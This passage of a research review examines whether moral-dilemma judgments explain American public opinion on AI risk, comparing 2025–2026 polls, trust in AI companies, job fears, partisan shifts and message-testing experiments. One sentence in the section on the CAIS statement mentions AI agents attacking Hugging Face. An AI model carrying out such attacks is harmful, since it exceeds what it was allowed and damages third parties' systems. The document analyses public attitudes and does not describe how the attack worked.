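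A dilemma only needs to resemble AI development in the respects that affect people's judgments. But outcomes in the standard trolley cases are certain, and people give less weight to consequences when outcomes are uncertain. These cases therefore lack at least one important feature of AI risk. The SARA questions come closer, since they included probabilities and the option of a delay.

### Do people accept the terms of the question?

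Participants may not believe a dilemma's stated risk, such as a 5% chance of harm. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* asked Americans to suppose that AI could read medical scans more accurately than people. 81% wanted a human to read the scans as well, and only 3% wanted AI alone. Some respondents may have doubted that AI was more accurate. Others may have accepted it but thought two readers would catch more errors than one, or wanted a doctor to be accountable for mistakes. The percentages don't show how many people had each reason.

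Many people also have their own estimate of the danger. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares used for comparison, the mean estimate was 16.2%, more than three times the median, so some researchers must have given very high figures. Estimates among the public probably vary at least as much.

These private estimates can change what a question means, including the SARA question about a delay that would cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. A participant who thinks the real risk is 50% may imagine a cut ten times as large, from 50% to 5%. Another, who thinks the risk is one in a million, may see almost no benefit in waiting. If the first supports the delay and the second opposes it, they may still agree about how much risk is acceptable. Researchers could check for this by asking participants afterwards what probability they had in mind.

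Respondents may also find the stated options hard to believe. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Just under two-thirds supported a pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe, yet most expected development to go ahead anyway. Someone who expects this may answer a question about a ten-year delay by expressing a wish rather than choosing between two futures they think possible.

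A 2023 survey shows what people dispute about AI risk when they aren't given the facts, as they would be in a dilemma. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The researchers then put it to a new sample, in which 31% disagreed, and asked people to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the objections into themes.

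| Reason for rejecting the statement | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will control AI | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5% |

*Some people gave more than one reason, and others gave none of these.*

Most of these reasons concern facts that the writer of a dilemma would stipulate. Even people who put other priorities first often did so because they thought climate change or war was a more immediate danger. One respondent asked why nobody could simply shut off the computer, an option the writer would rule out. Only the respondents who mentioned benefits came close to describing a trade-off, and some of them denied that there was any danger.

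Two people can therefore agree about every dilemma and still disagree about AI policy, because one thinks a catastrophe is possible and the other doesn't. The 2023 percentages may be out of date. "Not yet" is probably a less common answer now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What Americans say about AI

Recent American polls show widespread concern about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) questioned 3,488 adults in June, and Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares Pew's results with those of four other surveys. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports a second Quinnipiac poll, released on 30 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by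 the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

| Poll | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | More concerned than excited 52%; equally both 37%; more excited 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very 38%; somewhat 35%; not so concerned 14%; not at all 11% |
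| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Which concerns you more? | People using AI to harm humanity 52%; autonomous AI agents harming humanity 33% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | Not at all 45%; not so much 29%; some 21%; a lot 3% |
| AP-NORC, September | How fast is AI developing in the US? | Too fast 64%; about right 27%; too slow 8% |

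*Questions shortened. All are surveys of American adults.*

Roser concludes from the survival question that 73% of Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a reasonable reading, but the question measures concern, not probability. People who put the chance at 1% and at 60% could both be "very concerned". The 73% also doesn't show that most people fear an AI takeover, since human misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus, could threaten human survival too. More people worried about human misuse than about autonomous agents.

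CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is compatible with the Quinnipiac result, because people can worry about both this and misuse but still name misuse when they have to choose.

The same CBS poll's headline finding was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. That condition makes stopping sound temporary, which may have made it more attractive. A question about simply "stopping AI" could produce a very different number.

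The answer options also matter. Roser notes that many people choose a middle option when they can, which lowers the share with a positive view. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63% held that view in February, before the September debate, almost the same as the 64% who told AP-NORC in September that AI was developing too fast. Pew recorded 16% as not sure, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign of a sudden change in opinion about the pace of AI.

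Some poll questions include a downside to caution, which makes them slightly more like dilemmas. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Fox News reported in December 2025 that about eight in ten voters preferred careful development even when the alternative was staying ahead of China. These results suggest that many people support caution even when it means giving something up. But neither question specifies how large the loss would be, and respondents who expect little from AI give up little by accepting a delay.

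Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, review this kind of research and warn that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing. They also distinguish what people think about AI from how they feel about it and what they do. The Pew question mainly measures a feeling, while the question about safety standards measures a policy preference, so a moral judgment could influence one without influencing the other.

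### Do the same people's judgments match their attitudes?

Nobody seems to have published a study that correlates people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas with the same people's views on slowing or regulating AI, so the strength of that link is unknown. The closest studies compare attitudes to AI with other kinds of moral judgment.

The largest study, *Beyond Killer Robots*, uses a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, conducted by the polling company Ipsos in January 2026. Participants rated their support for six military uses of AI, ranging from advice on non-lethal tasks to lethal force without human control. Belief in AI's general benefits predicted support best, followed by a hawkish view of military force. Agreement with the principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for attitudes to fully autonomous lethal force, which the principle directly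 forbids, and had no broad relationship with support across the six uses.

A moral principle may therefore predict attitudes to cases that closely match it but reveal little about attitudes to AI in general. Surprisingly, the survey also found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military uses, perhaps because they thought their country needed to have such a dangerous technology.

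Participants in the study by Mun and colleagues appealed to rules more often when they rejected a use of AI. This is weak evidence that the rules caused the rejections, because participants gave their reasons after judging each use and may have been defending that judgment, as Haidt would predict.

Two earlier results also count against assuming a close match. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko's participants rated self-driving cars' decisions as highly as human drivers' but were less willing to let the cars decide. In the mouse experiment, answers to ordinary dilemmas did not predict who would press the button.

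### Trust, jobs and fairness

Distrust of AI companies could produce much of the same opposition without any judgment about sacrifice. Besides the 74% who had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, 78% of Americans in a May poll by CBS News (2026) thought that AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share thought they were trying to give themselves more power. Yet 71% thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so many people evidently expect benefits from companies whose motives they distrust.

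People who distrust AI companies don't necessarily trust politicians to control them. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Utah science teacher who complained that the government was letting companies "do whatever they want". Her objection is about who has power over AI, so it would remain even if she thought the chance of catastrophe was tiny.

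Concern about jobs is another strong candidate for explaining public attitudes to AI risk. TechSpot reports that 71% of Americans in Pew's June survey expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that protecting workers should be an important government priority, and nearly the same share said this about keeping AI under human control. In March, CBS News found that people who expected AI to reduce jobs were more likely to want the government to restrict it.

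That last result is only a correlation. Fear of unemployment may lead people to support restrictions, but a general dislike of AI could make people both expect job losses and want restrictions. Sacchi and Buzzelli describe an experiment that provides better evidence. It was part of a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries between 2024 and 2025. The researchers varied what happened to jobs and profits when firms adopted AI, then measured how strictly people wanted to regulate its use at work.

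People wanted the strictest rules when AI destroyed jobs without bringing firms any extra profit. Demand for strict rules fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. Left-leaning participants wanted stricter rules overall, but the employment scenario changed people's answers across the political spectrum. Because the researchers controlled the scenarios, this is good evidence that expected job losses can make people want regulation, at least of AI in the workplace. The results don't show how much people care about extinction.

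People wanted the strictest rules when job losses benefited nobody, rather than when the losses made firms richer. This complicates one explanation based on fairness, that people mainly resent owners who gain at their workers' expense. People seem to have been weighing the losses against the benefits.

Fairness may still matter in other ways. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes an Ipsos poll in which "workers" and "people like me" were among the groups that Americans thought least likely to benefit from AI. Someone who expects to be harmed while others benefit could object out of fairness, self-interest or both. To separate these motives, a survey would have to ask about technologies that harm other people but not the respondent.

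### Party and changes over time

The link between party allegiance and concern about AI is less obvious, because it has reversed. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) notes that in 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the two groups were level by June 2025, at 50% and 51%. In June 2026, Democrats were more likely to be concerned, by 56% to 49%.

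Moral judgments about sacrifice can't easily explain this reversal. If they are stable, they can't account for a large change within three years, and otherwise they are a poor explanation of anything lasting. A change in who holds power is a more plausible explanation. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but that Democrats' views had become far less favourable by 2026, under an administration that promotes AI and opposes many restrictions on it. The timing fits, but AI also changed a great deal over those two years.

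In 2021, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. By 2026, the ratio was more than five to one. The share who described themselves as angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. Moral judgments might affect who reacts most strongly to bad news about AI, but something else must have changed for concern to grow so quickly.

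Party doesn't explain most of the concern either, since about half of each party's supporters are more concerned than excited and the gap between them is only 7 points. The gap is wider on the pace of development, but majorities of both parties' supporters called it too fast in the AP-NORC poll (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens in early 2026, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

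These explanations probably overlap. A Democrat who distrusts Trump may also distrust AI executives and fear for her job, and each attitude can strengthen the others. Polls that report each attitude separately can't show which attitude came first. Even a survey that measures all of them can only show which best predicts support for regulation, unless it includes an experiment, like the one with the employment scenarios.

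### Which warnings move people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about several dangers of AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. This is evidence against the idea that most people oppose AI because they reject a gamble with humanity's survival. If that were their reason, warnings about extinction should be especially effective.

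Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how quickly an accelerating technology can improve, and they respond less to dangers unconnected to their own lives. The test doesn't show which is right. The researchers give a reason to doubt that the first explanation is enough, since they credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion. They think it worked because people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. On that account, the lack of a familiar example is a bigger obstacle than the subject of death.

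A simpler possibility is that people did not believe the warning. A parent can easily imagine a chatbot harming a lonely teenager, but may think human extinction is too unlikely to act on. Or the warning may have told people something they had already heard and accepted. About 60% of people in various polls were already concerned about losing control of AI, according to Trippenbach and colleagues. But in their own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

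These results don't contradict Quinnipiac's 73%. People may say they are concerned about human survival when a pollster raises the subject, but rarely think about it otherwise. The message test is evidence that fear of extinction was not the main source of opposition to AI, at least in 2025. It is weaker evidence about the end of 2026, because the researchers ran it before Coxon's posts and the public argument that followed. Several of them also work for organisations that want to influence AI policy, and they set out to find messages that would mobilise people rather than to explain their views.

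### What dilemmas can still show

Dilemmas are still useful. Plunkett and Greene defend trolley cases on the grounds that they reveal how moral thinking works even if they can't predict behaviour, and this defence applies to attitudes too. Chen and Xie, for example, found that mentioning a robot's engineers lowered support for its choice. An experiment like this can show that a feature matters even if people's answers are unstable, because the instability adds noise to every group alike.

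The employment experiment in 11 countries used the same method. Its scenarios were imaginary but described something people expect to happen, and the researchers asked directly about regulation, so they didn't have to infer policy attitudes from answers to trolley problems. Similar experiments on catastrophic risk could change one feature at a time, such as whether voters had approved the risk, whether the benefits went to everyone or only to shareholders, or whether other countries had also agreed to slow down.

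Such an experiment would show that consent, for example, can change people's views about a policy, but not how much of the existing opposition to AI comes from a lack of consent. A feature that has a large effect in a story can have a small one among people who are thinking about their jobs. To estimate how much consent contributes, researchers would have to measure people's moral judgments, private estimates of the risk, trust in companies, expectations about jobs and party allegiance in the same survey, then see how well each predicts support for slowing AI. About 780 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.1, which would account for only 1% of the variance. The SARA researchers may already have some of the necessary data, since they asked Australians about both trade-offs and government priorities.
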